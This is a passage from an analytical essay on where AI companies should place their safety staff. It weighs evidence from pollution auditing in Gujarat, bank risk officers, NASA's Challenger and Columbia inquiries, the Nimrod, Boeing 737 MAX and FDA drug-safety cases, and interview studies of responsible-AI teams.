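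Some evidence hints at the effects of the separate parts. Reported pollution at the treated factories jumped about a quarter of a standard deviation above its existing trend when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so another change that year could explain the jump. Auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

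The Gujarat auditors worked for outside firms, so the result applies most directly to outside evaluators that AI companies hire. A study that Duflo and colleagues cite is more relevant to internal teams. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one credit rating agency that both judged complex bundles of debt but had different relationships with the agency's customers. The surveillance team's judgments were more accurate than those of the business-oriented ratings team, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades.

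### Believing your own side

Gujarat's auditors probably knew that many of their readings were false, but a safety researcher who approves a dangerous model may be sincere. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), people's judgments shifted towards the side they were affiliated with. Participants had a clear incentive to be objective in their private judgments, but these were also biased and were consistent with their public statements, which suggests that participants believed what they were saying.

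If that is right, promising a safety researcher confidentiality or a bonus for accuracy will only partly help. Such promises can discourage deliberate lying, but people can't correct a bias they don't know they have. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual form of this bias "moral seduction" and argues that professionals such as accountants are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

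This seems to conflict with Gujarat, where changing the incentives worked well. The type of judgment may explain the difference. An auditor who puts a probe in a chimney gets a number, and can misreport it only by deliberately writing down a different one. A safety researcher may have to decide whether a model that misled its user in three tests out of 200 was confused or deceptive, which leaves much more room for a sincere mistake in the convenient direction. The Gujarat reforms also stopped factories from choosing their auditors, so some of the improvement could have come from auditors feeling less loyal to the factories rather than from the change in pay.

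These findings suggest that embedding is riskier than it appears from the hospital studies. An embedded safety engineer becomes affiliated with the product team, and this can affect her judgment even if nobody pressures her. Affiliation can also bias a separate safety team. Its members may sincerely overestimate a danger because their colleagues all believe in it, and moving them further from the product team could make this worse.

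Hiding the affiliation might work better than paying people to ignore it. A company could ask reviewers to grade test results without telling them which model is about to launch or which team ran the test. This is easy with a conversation transcript, but harder if the reviewer has worked on the model for six months. Moore and colleagues studied judgments in an experiment, where people have little time to form loyalties and no careers at stake, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real company.

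### Senior risk officers in banks

Banks offer evidence about whether a risk officer's rank matters. Many have a chief risk officer, who oversees risk across the whole company, but the job can range from a top executive post to a title that exists to satisfy regulators. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) scored the risk management of 72 large American banking groups every year from 1994 to 2009. These groups held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

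The score combined six facts. Four were about the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive and among the bank's five best-paid people, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether it had an independent director with experience in finance, and whether it met more often than average. Ellul and Yerramilli used a statistical method to set how much each fact counted instead of choosing the weights themselves.

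They measured a bank's risk by its average share return on the worst 5% of trading days each year. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on those days. Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had smaller share losses on their worst days in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. A bank scoring one standard deviation above average had losses about 11% smaller on those days.

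The obvious objection is that cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. Suppose half of all banks are cautious and lose 4% on their worst days, while the other half are bold and lose 6%. If 80% of the cautious banks and 20% of the bold ones appoint a powerful risk officer, banks with a powerful officer will lose 4.4% on average and the others 5.6%. Average losses are then about a fifth lower at banks with a powerful officer, even though the officers have no effect.

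The bias could also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take large risks might hire a strong risk officer, which would make strong officers look useless. Ellul and Yerramilli tested for this by examining banks after the 1998 Russian financial crisis. Those with the largest losses on their worst days that year had weaker risk management over the following decade, and didn't strengthen it more than other banks did. This fits the idea that some banks have a lasting culture of taking risks and neglecting controls, so the objection about careful banks is serious.

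Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time to remove the effect of any caution that is a permanent part of a bank's culture. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation, its losses on the worst days were about 13% smaller the following year, or roughly 4.1% instead of 4.7%. But a bank that becomes more cautious might promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets at the same time, in which case the promotion wouldn't have caused the smaller losses.

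Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule this out too, by predicting each bank's score from how much *other* banks of a similar size had strengthened their controls between 1998 and 2000. The result held up, but this method assumes that those changes affected a bank's later risk only through its own controls. Banks of similar size often have similar customers and face similar regulators, so I would treat this as moderate support rather than proof. Ellul and Yerramilli think that both explanations matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

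Other details make the case for a high-ranking officer weaker than the overall score suggests. An apparent link between high scores and smaller holdings of risky mortgage securities during the crisis disappeared once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of them. That link would have been good evidence that risk officers had stopped bad bets. When the researchers replaced the score with separate measures of the officer's relative pay and the board committee, neither had a clear effect within a bank over time. During the crisis, smaller losses on the worst days were associated mainly with the quality of the board's oversight, and higher profits mainly with the officer's pay.

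Promoting the head of safety may do little if the board can't understand her reports. Only 31% of the yearly observations in the study were of banks whose risk committee had an independent director with financial experience. An AI company could ask how many of its directors would understand a report on whether a model can hide its abilities.

Ellul and Yerramilli's score leaves out the reporting line, so it can't show whether a risk officer should report to the board or to the chief executive. Reporting directly to the board might help warnings get through, as the Army safety officer's access to the commander does. But careful banks may be more likely to set up this arrangement, so comparing banks with and without it would have the same problem as comparing their scores.

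Regulators sometimes require banks to strengthen their risk management, so careful banks aren't the only ones that do. *Risk governance*, a study of American banks after regulators demanded higher standards, links formal board practices for deciding how much risk to accept with better performance. Banks can still differ in how quickly and willingly they comply.

Both banking studies mostly measure what happened to the banks and their shareholders. A risk officer who protects shareholders is doing what the chief executive should want anyway. An AI safety head may have to argue for a test that costs the company $40m and mostly protects other people. The banking studies are weak evidence on whether higher rank would help her win. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with strong risk management had higher share returns during the crisis but not in normal years.

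### Which conditions hold for an AI release

The hospital and Gujarat results are compatible because the situations differed. Pharmacists helped from inside the team when errors were frequent, the pharmacists' advice was quick to follow and everyone wanted the patient to recover. Independent auditors helped when the people they checked could profit from a false report. An AI release can resemble either situation, depending on what the safety team has found and when.

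| | Pharmacists on rounds | Auditors in Gujarat | AI releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often is there something to correct? | Most weeks | At every round of audits | Often for everyday faults, very rarely for catastrophes |
| What does it cost to act on a warning? | A changed prescription | New equipment or less production | Anything from an hour's work to a delayed launch |
| Does the checked party gain from a false report? | Rarely | Yes | Yes, if the truth would delay the launch |
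| Can someone else repeat the check? | Partly, from patient records | Yes, within weeks | Yes for many tests, but hardly for judgments about rare dangers |

The hospital is the better comparison for safety work early in development. If a safety engineer notices that a chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines and suggests extra training examples, the product team can add them that afternoon, and it wants the fault fixed as much as she does. The Boston pharmacist made about nine recommendations a week, so doctors had many chances to see that the advice was good. An engineer working on everyday faults could build trust in the same way.

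A safety engineer who looks only for catastrophic abilities may have nothing to report for a year and then have to ask for a month's delay. The product team will have had little chance to learn whether her warnings are reliable. This is an argument for also giving embedded safety staff some ordinary work, although friendships formed through that work could bias their judgment.

By the week before launch, the situation is closer to the one in Gujarat. The product head's bonus and the company's revenue may depend on a clean result, as a factory's costs did there. A sensible company would then not let the product head choose the testers, set their budget or decide whether to rehire them. It could assign testers to models at random and have the board pay for the tests from a separate fund.

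Auditors also need to be paid enough to do the work. Even honest auditors in Gujarat couldn't have done $800 of work for $480. AI testers given one week for four weeks of testing have the same problem, and they will be tempted to fill the gaps in their report with assumptions. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client works. AI testers may need months to learn a model's tools and history, so using a new tester for every launch would probably be a mistake.

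Repeat checks are harder to copy. If a company repeats a random 20% of test results, someone who falsifies ten of them has an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). With one crucial result per launch, the chance is only 20%, so the company should repeat every test that could stop a launch. A second team can often run the same test on the same model, whereas pollution is harder to recheck because a factory's emissions change from day to day. But repeating a test only catches errors in carrying it out. If the test is a poor guide to what the model will do in public, both teams will get the same misleading answer.

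A more basic difference is that the people who assigned the auditors in Gujarat gained nothing from a false report. Inside an AI company, the board and the chief executive usually want the launch too, so taking the choice of testers away from the product head removes only part of the conflict. The banks' risk officers were in the same position. For testers to be as independent as the Gujarat auditors, an outsider such as a regulator or an insurer would need to choose them.

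Somebody also has to act on what the testers find. The factories that cleaned up were mostly those facing closure or a power cut, and accurate reports alone did little to change the others. If an AI company's leaders would launch a product whatever the findings, independent testing will give them a more accurate account of the danger but won't stop the launch.

An AI company could learn more from an experiment on its own teams than from any of these studies. It could put safety engineers into a randomly chosen half of its product teams for six months, leave the other half with the central safety unit, and have someone outside both groups count the faults that reach customers. Both halves would need the same number of safety staff per product, to avoid the problem with the extra pharmacist in the general ward study. The experiment would measure how placement affects ordinary faults and how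 long product teams wait for advice, but it wouldn't settle anything about catastrophes.

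## Accident inquiries in spaceflight, aviation and drug regulation

Organisations rarely let outsiders read their internal messages about a decision that went wrong, but a fatal accident may force them to. Official inquiries can therefore describe in detail where the safety staff sat in the organisation, who paid them and what they did in the days before the accident. Two such inquiries examined NASA's Space Shuttle.

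### Challenger and the staff nobody mentioned

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers from the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had discussed the launch by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission. In a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", the commissioners wrote that they had heard many hours of testimony before they realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

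NASA's chief engineer in Washington was in charge of safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of shuttle hardware. Most safety groups at the Kennedy Space Center reported to supervisors whose job was to get shuttles ready to fly. The Johnson Space Center had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware.

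The Rogers Commission, which investigated the 1986 Challenger accident, concluded that NASA's Kennedy and Marshall space centers had put their safety offices under the people whose work those offices were meant to check. Marshall's safety workforce had also shrunk as flights became more frequent. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982, and managers apparently believed that routine flights would need less checking.

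Reporting lines explain only part of the failure. The first nine shuttle flights had one case of O-ring trouble in the joints between booster segments. More than half the missions from the tenth flight through the twenty-fifth, *Challenger*'s last, had some. Marshall's quality director said the pattern "jumps off the page" once somebody assembles the data, but nobody had. His office could have done so without veto power or a change in whom it reported to.

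In 1983, the director of safety at Johnson Space Center submitted a change that ended the requirement for offices such as Marshall Space Flight Center to report flight-safety problems and trends to the shuttle's central managers. He later said he had been trying to streamline the system. Marshall then placed a formal launch constraint on six flights because it considered O-ring damage serious enough to justify not launching, but it told nobody outside the center.

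The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office independent of NASA's programmes, with direct authority across the agency. NASA created a new post that reported directly to the head of the agency and hired George Rodney from the aerospace company Martin Marietta to fill it. But Rodney didn't receive direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in NASA, and the programmes and centres they served continued to fund them. In 1990, Congress's auditors found that NASA still had no independent and effective safety organisation and recommended funding it centrally, but NASA didn't do so.

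### Columbia and the staff who kept quiet

On 16 January 2003, insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. The damaged wing failed during re-entry on 1 February, killing the crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes a safety organisation that the shuttle programme largely paid for. The programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from each centre's safety office. One manager at Johnson Space Center represented the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters at the same time. He also ran a pre-launch review for headquarters, in which NASA expected him to assess his own activities independently.

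The headquarters safety office signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly, so on paper it could have held up a launch. But it had little real authority because it lacked the staff to do its own detailed analysis. Launches also had to pass a readiness review, which served as a release gate. After foam hit a booster on a flight a few months before the accident, the review for the next mission accepted an argument for flying that a senior manager later called "lousy" in an email.

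While *Columbia* was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it. A product head could similarly deny a safety team the computing time for a test, then ask for evidence that the model is dangerous.

NASA's safety staff were absent from the important meetings in 1986, and in 2003 they attended but said almost nothing. The hospital pharmacists described earlier helped by joining the ward round, but they knew more about drugs than the doctors did. NASA's safety staff could either approve the engineers' analysis or argue in committee against people who nearly always had more information than they did.

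NASA had also let an independent panel that reviewed shuttle hazards gradually lose its independence. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* (Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, 2004) traces how this happened. When NASA set up the panel in 1981, its members came from safety offices. The shuttle programme asked to send advisers, who later became members and then began to lead the panel. By 2000 the programme ran it, and programme representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. The panel could review only new problems, which excluded the foam. NASA dropped a proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes after an uproar.

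Some managers thought NASA's safety staff had too much influence. A 1995 review led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, recommended reducing the agency's safety work and referred to a "safety shield conspiracy". The phrase accused the safety staff of justifying their own work, and the amount of paperwork gave the accusation some support. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted 4,222 tracked items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and had not reviewed more than a third of those waivers in ten years. The critics could have been right that NASA had too much safety paperwork but wrong to cut the staff, since someone has to review old waivers.

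### NASA's technical authority

The board wanted to take control of technical requirements away from the people responsible for cost and schedule. It recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters, that would set the shuttle's standards, decide every waiver request and verify that each flight was ready. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so the programme could no longer reclassify a danger as a maintenance problem. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a board member, as quoted by Warwick in FlightGlobal. Separately, the board wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own funding and direct command of the programme's safety staff. It predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes.

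Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) reports that by April 2005 NASA officials said they had designated an independently funded authority to act as an engineering "conscience". In this first version, the chief engineer delegated power to individual experts called technical warrant holders. Each covered a system, such as the orbiter, or a discipline, such as software. Their pay for this work came from a central pool, and they didn't report to a programme manager. On human safety, they had the same authority as the programme manager, and headquarters settled disagreements.

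The arrangement lasted about a year. In 2006 Michael Griffin, who had become Administrator the year before, ended the individual warrants and gave their authority to the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. Those departments set the technical requirements for safe operation, the programme manager certified that the shuttle met them, and the safety office certified that the manager had complied. Their separate chains of command met only at the Administrator's office.

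Several years later, NASA (2013) still described separate programmatic and technical lines of authority. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* lists engineering, safety and health as the three branches of the technical side. A briefing hosted by the National Academies explains that engineering authority runs through the directors of NASA's centres, and that the people who hold it are funded from outside the programmes they check.

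Griffin's version gives power to engineers who know the hardware. The warrant system could do this only through a network of contacts. But Griffin's version is somewhat less independent, because an engineering department may have to judge work that its own members did for the programme.

The new system got an early test in 2006. NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer were still worried about foam, and both formally recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery*. Griffin overruled them, but this time their objection was in writing and he was accountable for the decision. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* returned safely.

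The shuttle flew 22 more missions after *Columbia* without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. If the risk had stayed at its earlier average of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 67%. NASA also changed the fuel tank and began inspecting shuttles for damage in orbit, and these changes may have mattered more than the reforms.

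### Independent of managers, close to engineers

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, and Cutcher-Gershenfeld argue that safety staff should be independent of project management but not of engineering. Leveson says people misunderstand this when they hear that safety staff need independence. The two also want safety staff to have a direct link to decision-makers and open communication with most of the organisation. They think NASA doomed its new safety group after *Challenger* by placing it in the headquarters quality organisation. Engineers held quality work in low regard, and the placement separated safety specialists from the people designing the spacecraft.

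Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, lists starting too late among the reasons safety efforts waste money, along with isolation and a focus on compliance. As with the late tests that McGregor and Hostetler warned about, a hazard found just before launch gives managers a strong reason to ask for a waiver. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's book on the subject, adds that keeping a log of hazards isn't enough. Engineers can't read volumes of analysis to find the line about their own component, so safety staff have to put that information where engineers make decisions.

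*Columbia* is an awkward example for this argument because its safety staff lacked both independence and involvement. A failed satellite launch in 1999 makes it easier to separate the two. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes how an engineer preparing flight data for a Titan rocket typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476. The manufacturer's own quality staff verified only that the form had all the right signatures. An outside firm did independent checks, but one of its offices checked the designed value, which was correct, and another tested the software with default values. Nobody tested the value used in the flight, and everyone thought somebody else was testing it.

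The outside firm was independent, but it didn't know that someone had typed the data in by hand. An AI company could create the same problem by giving an outside tester a standard version of a model while customers get one with different tools and instructions. The tester's report could then be honest and accurate but describe a system that customers don't use.

After Woods advised the *Columbia* board, congressional staff asked him how to design a safety organisation that would do what he recommended. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) answers that it must be independent, involved, informed and informative, but that these requirements conflict. Independence and involvement are hard to combine because an office with influence with senior leaders can lose touch with operations, while one that joins in daily decisions finds it harder to question them.

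Woods also describes a problem he calls "cold water and an empty gun", in which safety staff raise doubts about a project but have nothing to offer when its managers ask for help. He therefore wants safety organisations to control substantial resources of their own, for example to pay for new training when they find a weakness. An AI safety team with its own engineers could give the product team a working filter when it reports a problem. This should reduce friction, though it would also give the safety team a reason to defend its filter.

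*How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* proposes a compromise from the oil and gas industry. Safety experts would work in each operating unit, where they can spot problems quickly, but report to senior specialists on an independent line. This resembles the Army's direct support. The design is based on cases of failure at one company, so it still needs a trial.

### Nimrod's safety paperwork

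On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published its report, The Nimrod Review, in 2009. Much of the report concerns the aircraft's safety case, a document meant to identify hazards and show that the aircraft was acceptably safe.

Three organisations worked on the document. BAE Systems, which was responsible for the aircraft's design, did most of the analysis. A project team in the Ministry of Defence managed the contract and had to keep the aircraft airworthy and affordable. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished. The project team didn't notice,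 and QinetiQ's staff supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave thought the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had therefore treated the safety case as a form to complete. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* quotes him calling the result a "culture of paper safety". He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, which had led officials to put financial targets ahead of airworthiness.

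QinetiQ, the adviser, was already a separate company with a duty to question the work, so more structural independence would have made little difference. The problem was that it hadn't read the reports and nobody noticed. An AI company that pays an outside firm to endorse its safety report has the same problem if nobody asks which claims the firm checked.

The British government created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying from outside the project teams, and it later became part of the Defence Safety Authority. The RAF retired its Nimrod patrol aircraft also in 2010, so the Nimrod has no safety record under the new regulator to compare with its earlier one.

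### Boeing engineers acting for the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing engineers had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf.

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to help approve aircraft because it has fewer staff and knows less about each design. Under the older system, the agency appointed individual engineers, who dealt with it directly. From 2009, Boeing ran a unit that selected and managed the engineers doing this work, called authorised representatives. Boeing paid their salaries, but they owed a duty to the regulator. They were therefore embedded safety staff with formal power to withhold approval.

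An investigation by the majority staff of the House transportation committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and had considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test and didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

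Better placement inside Boeing wouldn't have solved everything. The committee's staff also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, including over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables. But a separate expert committee, appointed by the transportation secretary, concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was effective and that the FAA should keep it.

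Congress kept delegation too, but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now approves the representatives a manufacturer selects, and the law forbids the company from interfering with their work. An expert panel reviewed Boeing's arrangements in 2024 and found fewer opportunities for retaliation than before, but warned that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides who loses work first.

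### The drug-safety office after Vioxx

Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after five years on sale, when a company trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had an Office of Drug Safety that studied medicines already on the market. It was separate from the Office of New Drugs, which had approved Vioxx, but could only advise it. The people who had approved a drug therefore also decided whether to restrict it in light of later evidence. This put them in a similar position to the students in Staw's experiment.

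David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, told the Senate in November 2004 that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions about Vioxx. In 2006, Congress's auditors found that the FDA had no clear process for deciding what to do about drugs already on sale, and that the safety office, though a separate unit with its own experts, had no independent power to act. The office had gone through eight directors in ten years, and its staff often didn't learn what had happened to their recommendations.

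Some senators wanted to put drug safety in a fully independent centre. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, preferred to put safety staff on the teams that review new drugs, and to give the safety and review offices joint authority over safety decisions after approval. Its reasoning, which was close to Leveson's, was that a drug's risks have to be judged against its benefits, and a separate agency would mostly hear about harm.

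In 2007, Congress gave the FDA stronger powers to demand new studies and warnings. The agency agreed in 2009 that the two offices would have an equal voice on major safety problems, but auditors noted that year that it had not yet given the safety office the authority it had planned to.

A dispute over the diabetes drug Avandia tested the new balance in 2010. The head of the safety office wanted it withdrawn, the head of the approval office wanted it to remain on sale, and their common superior severely restricted it. This arrangement resembles Dewatripont and Tirole's two advocates and a judge. The FDA lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a new analysis of a large trial found no increase in heart attacks compared with standard treatments. The reform gave the safety office more influence, but in this case the office had probably overestimated the danger. If the reform were judged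 by the number of drugs restricted, the Avandia decision would still count as a success.

### Different gaps in each case

Safety staff who depended on the people they checked are common in these cases, but so are separate units that lacked information or power.

| Case | Did the people it checked pay or direct it? | Did it have the important information? | Could it stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
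| NASA safety staff, *Challenger* | Often | No, because nobody had assembled it | No |
| NASA safety staff, *Columbia* | Largely | Little of its own | On paper |
| Independent checkers, Titan rocket | No sign that this mattered | No | Unclear |
| Independent adviser, Nimrod | The project team hired it | Yes, in reports it didn't read | It could withhold its support |
| Boeing's authorised representatives | Yes | Some of it | They could withhold approval |
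| FDA drug-safety office | No, but the approving office controlled the outcome | Yes | No |

Changing a reporting line addresses only a safety team's independence. It might have helped Boeing's representatives, who had both information and power. It would not have helped the Titan's checkers, who needed to know how the flight data had reached the rocket, or the FDA office, which needed the power to act on what it already knew. A company that moves its AI safety team to a new executive after an incident should first work out whether the team lacked independence, information or power.

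The cases also suggest that a written rule putting safety first is not enough by itself. NASA told the *Columbia* board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of trouble, but managers sometimes disregarded calls to stop, and engineers who were worried about the foam feared ridicule.

### What an inquiry can't see

The shuttle completed 87 flights between the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents while its safety staff depended on the programme for funding, so that dependence can't by itself explain the loss of *Columbia*. It may have raised the risk on every flight, but an inquiry into one accident can't measure by how much.

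Finding the same arrangement in many accidents also doesn't show that it helped cause them. Suppose that 80% of organisations pay their safety staff out of the budgets of the projects those staff check, and that this has no effect on accidents. Investigators would still find it in about 80% of the disasters they studied. They would need to compare that figure with the share among similar organisations that had no disaster, but they seldom do.

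The Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined organisations with good records: the Navy's SUBSAFE and nuclear reactor programmes, and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently verifies Air Force launches. Of the launches Aerospace verified, 2.9% failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial launches. But the board chose these organisations because they had succeeded, and military launches differ from commercial ones in their budgets and rockets. The Titan failure also occurred on an Air Force launch, after the programme had cut Aerospace's help with monitoring software by more than half.

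Investigators also know the outcome, which made the foam look like a danger that everyone should have seen. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld point out that before the accident, the foam waiver was one of thousands, and engineers had repeatedly tried and failed to fix the problem. A safety officer who objected to every item with similar evidence would have grounded the shuttle, and nobody has counted how many of those objections would have been false alarms.

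The inquiries aren't fully independent of one another. The *Columbia* board built on the Rogers Commission's work, and Haddon-Cave drew explicit parallels with *Columbia*. Investigators are more likely to find a silent safety programme if they have read about one in an earlier inquiry.

Reviews written before an accident avoid the problem of hindsight. Congress's auditors criticised NASA's funding of safety in 1990. A review team found in 1999 that NASA's safety organisation was not independent enough, and a task force reported in 2002 that nobody independent could halt a critical part of a mission. But in 1995 Kraft's team had judged the shuttle about as safe as technology allowed, and in 1996 NASA's permanent safety advisory panel found that streamlining the programme had not created unacceptable risks. By 2002, three of the five reviews, including the two most recent, supported the critics,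 but an executive could still have quoted an expert on either side.

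## Responsible AI teams at Microsoft, Google and Meta

Interviews, unlike accident inquiries, can cover a safety team's routine efforts to get its work onto another team's schedule. Most interview research at AI companies concerns what the industry calls responsible AI, which includes fairness, privacy and the ability to explain a model's decisions. The staff in these studies were more likely to check whether a recommendation system treated sellers unfairly than whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But like other safety staff, they wanted changes to products that other people ran.

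### Interviews from 2019 to 2023

Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). The interviewees had jobs ranging from engineering to law, and 21 lived in the United States. Eleven did their responsible-AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs, and 14 did it alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use.

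Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 professionals and interviewed 25 for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most interviewees worked, or had worked, on ethics at technology companies with at least 6,000 employees. Four worked in machine learning and had no ethics role, so they could describe how ethics staff looked to people outside that work.

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) spoke to 23 people from 17 companies for *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*. All had worked on fairness with people in other jobs, such as data scientists working with designers. Seventeen gave interviews and 12 took part in workshops; six did both.

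These studies contain little about chatbots and other generative AI, so they are best read as a record of how technology companies treated their ethics staff before the race to release such products.

### Late involvement and little authority

Product teams often consulted ethics staff just before release, when the model was already trained. The ethics staff then had to ask for a delay or accept a superficial fix. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if the two sides talked earlier. Staff who had reviewed products at the idea stage reported better experiences. Leveson similarly warns about hazards that engineers discover just before launch.

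One reason product teams didn't come to the ethics teams sooner is that nobody made them. Product managers controlled the schedule and usually the money. If an ethics worker thought a model needed a better dataset, she might have to persuade the product manager to pay for it. One former employee of a large company said a typical reply was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Another said that sometimes no vice president would back the ethics team when it got in the way of a launch.

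Rakova and colleagues presented their early results at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed what would help. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto over AI systems that nobody could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop on responsible AI and wouldn't have to bear the consequences of the vetoes. Such a veto would also leave nobody to weigh its downsides, which is the problem with the eight-week test in the launch example.

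### Working on goodwill

Without authority, ethics staff relied on persuasion. One told Ali and colleagues that she was supposed to message engineers, but not too often. Another identified the most influential person on each product team and made sure that person was in the room. A third almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead said, "I'm here to help you make a better product."

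Most product teams were friendly, but ethics staff tended to work closely with interested teams and sometimes gave up on the others. This is a serious weakness of a service arrangement, because the teams that don't want help may be the ones building the riskiest products. One director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. Academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew whether their companies had a responsible-AI team. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team.

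Some staff used another team's authority to get product teams to consider fairness. A data scientist told Deng, Yildirim and colleagues that his company had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist. The company already required every product team to complete a privacy questionnaire before launch, so his team added fairness questions to it. Nobody had to persuade product teams to fill it in, and people from other teams began asking to work on fairness. This is good evidence that a small requirement can achieve more than a lot of persuasion. But the tactic worked because the company already took privacy seriously, and everyone who described it worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees. The data scientist doubted that it would last and wanted the company's leaders to give fairness its own resources.

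Goodwill also disappears when people change jobs. An intern at a large company had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what the team had already tried. Software companies reorganise often, and this probably does less harm to a team with a formal right to review products than to one that relies on friendships with engineers.

### Product measures and personal risk

Ethics staff at product companies often had to justify their work by measures such as clicks, new customers and the share of customers who leave. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they lacked measures of what their work achieved. The intern with three bosses had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by making it less engaging, but he never saw any that was strong enough. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the company was comparing a task it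 could measure with one it couldn't, and the staff doing the second had to prove its value.

Some staff responded by inventing their own numbers. One product manager scored each model from 1 to 10, giving a low score if its team had done no fairness analysis. "Engineers, they just don't like low scores," the manager told Deng, Yildirim and colleagues. Others worried that such scores missed much of the harm they were supposed to represent.

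Most of the companies in the study didn't count fairness work in annual evaluations, so it fell to a few people who cared enough to do it anyway. One machine-learning engineer wrote a short course on fairness in her spare time, and her company made it standard material for new employees.

Those people could also take on considerable risks. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work told Ali and colleagues that he left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to act as a whistleblower, with no protection. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) describes a contrasting arrangement in England, where the National Health Service requires makers of health software to name a clinical safety officer. This officer is a senior clinician who is accountable for the product's safety documents and must hold a current professional registration. An employer may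 still dismiss the officer, but a registered clinician also has professional duties that the employer didn't set.

### What later studies confirm and revise

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check on these findings, reviewing 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It makes one important revision to the older account: since about 2023, studies have increasingly found companies with specialised staff, regular fairness tests, review committees and mandatory checklists. Some companies include documentation in employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they had noticed a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

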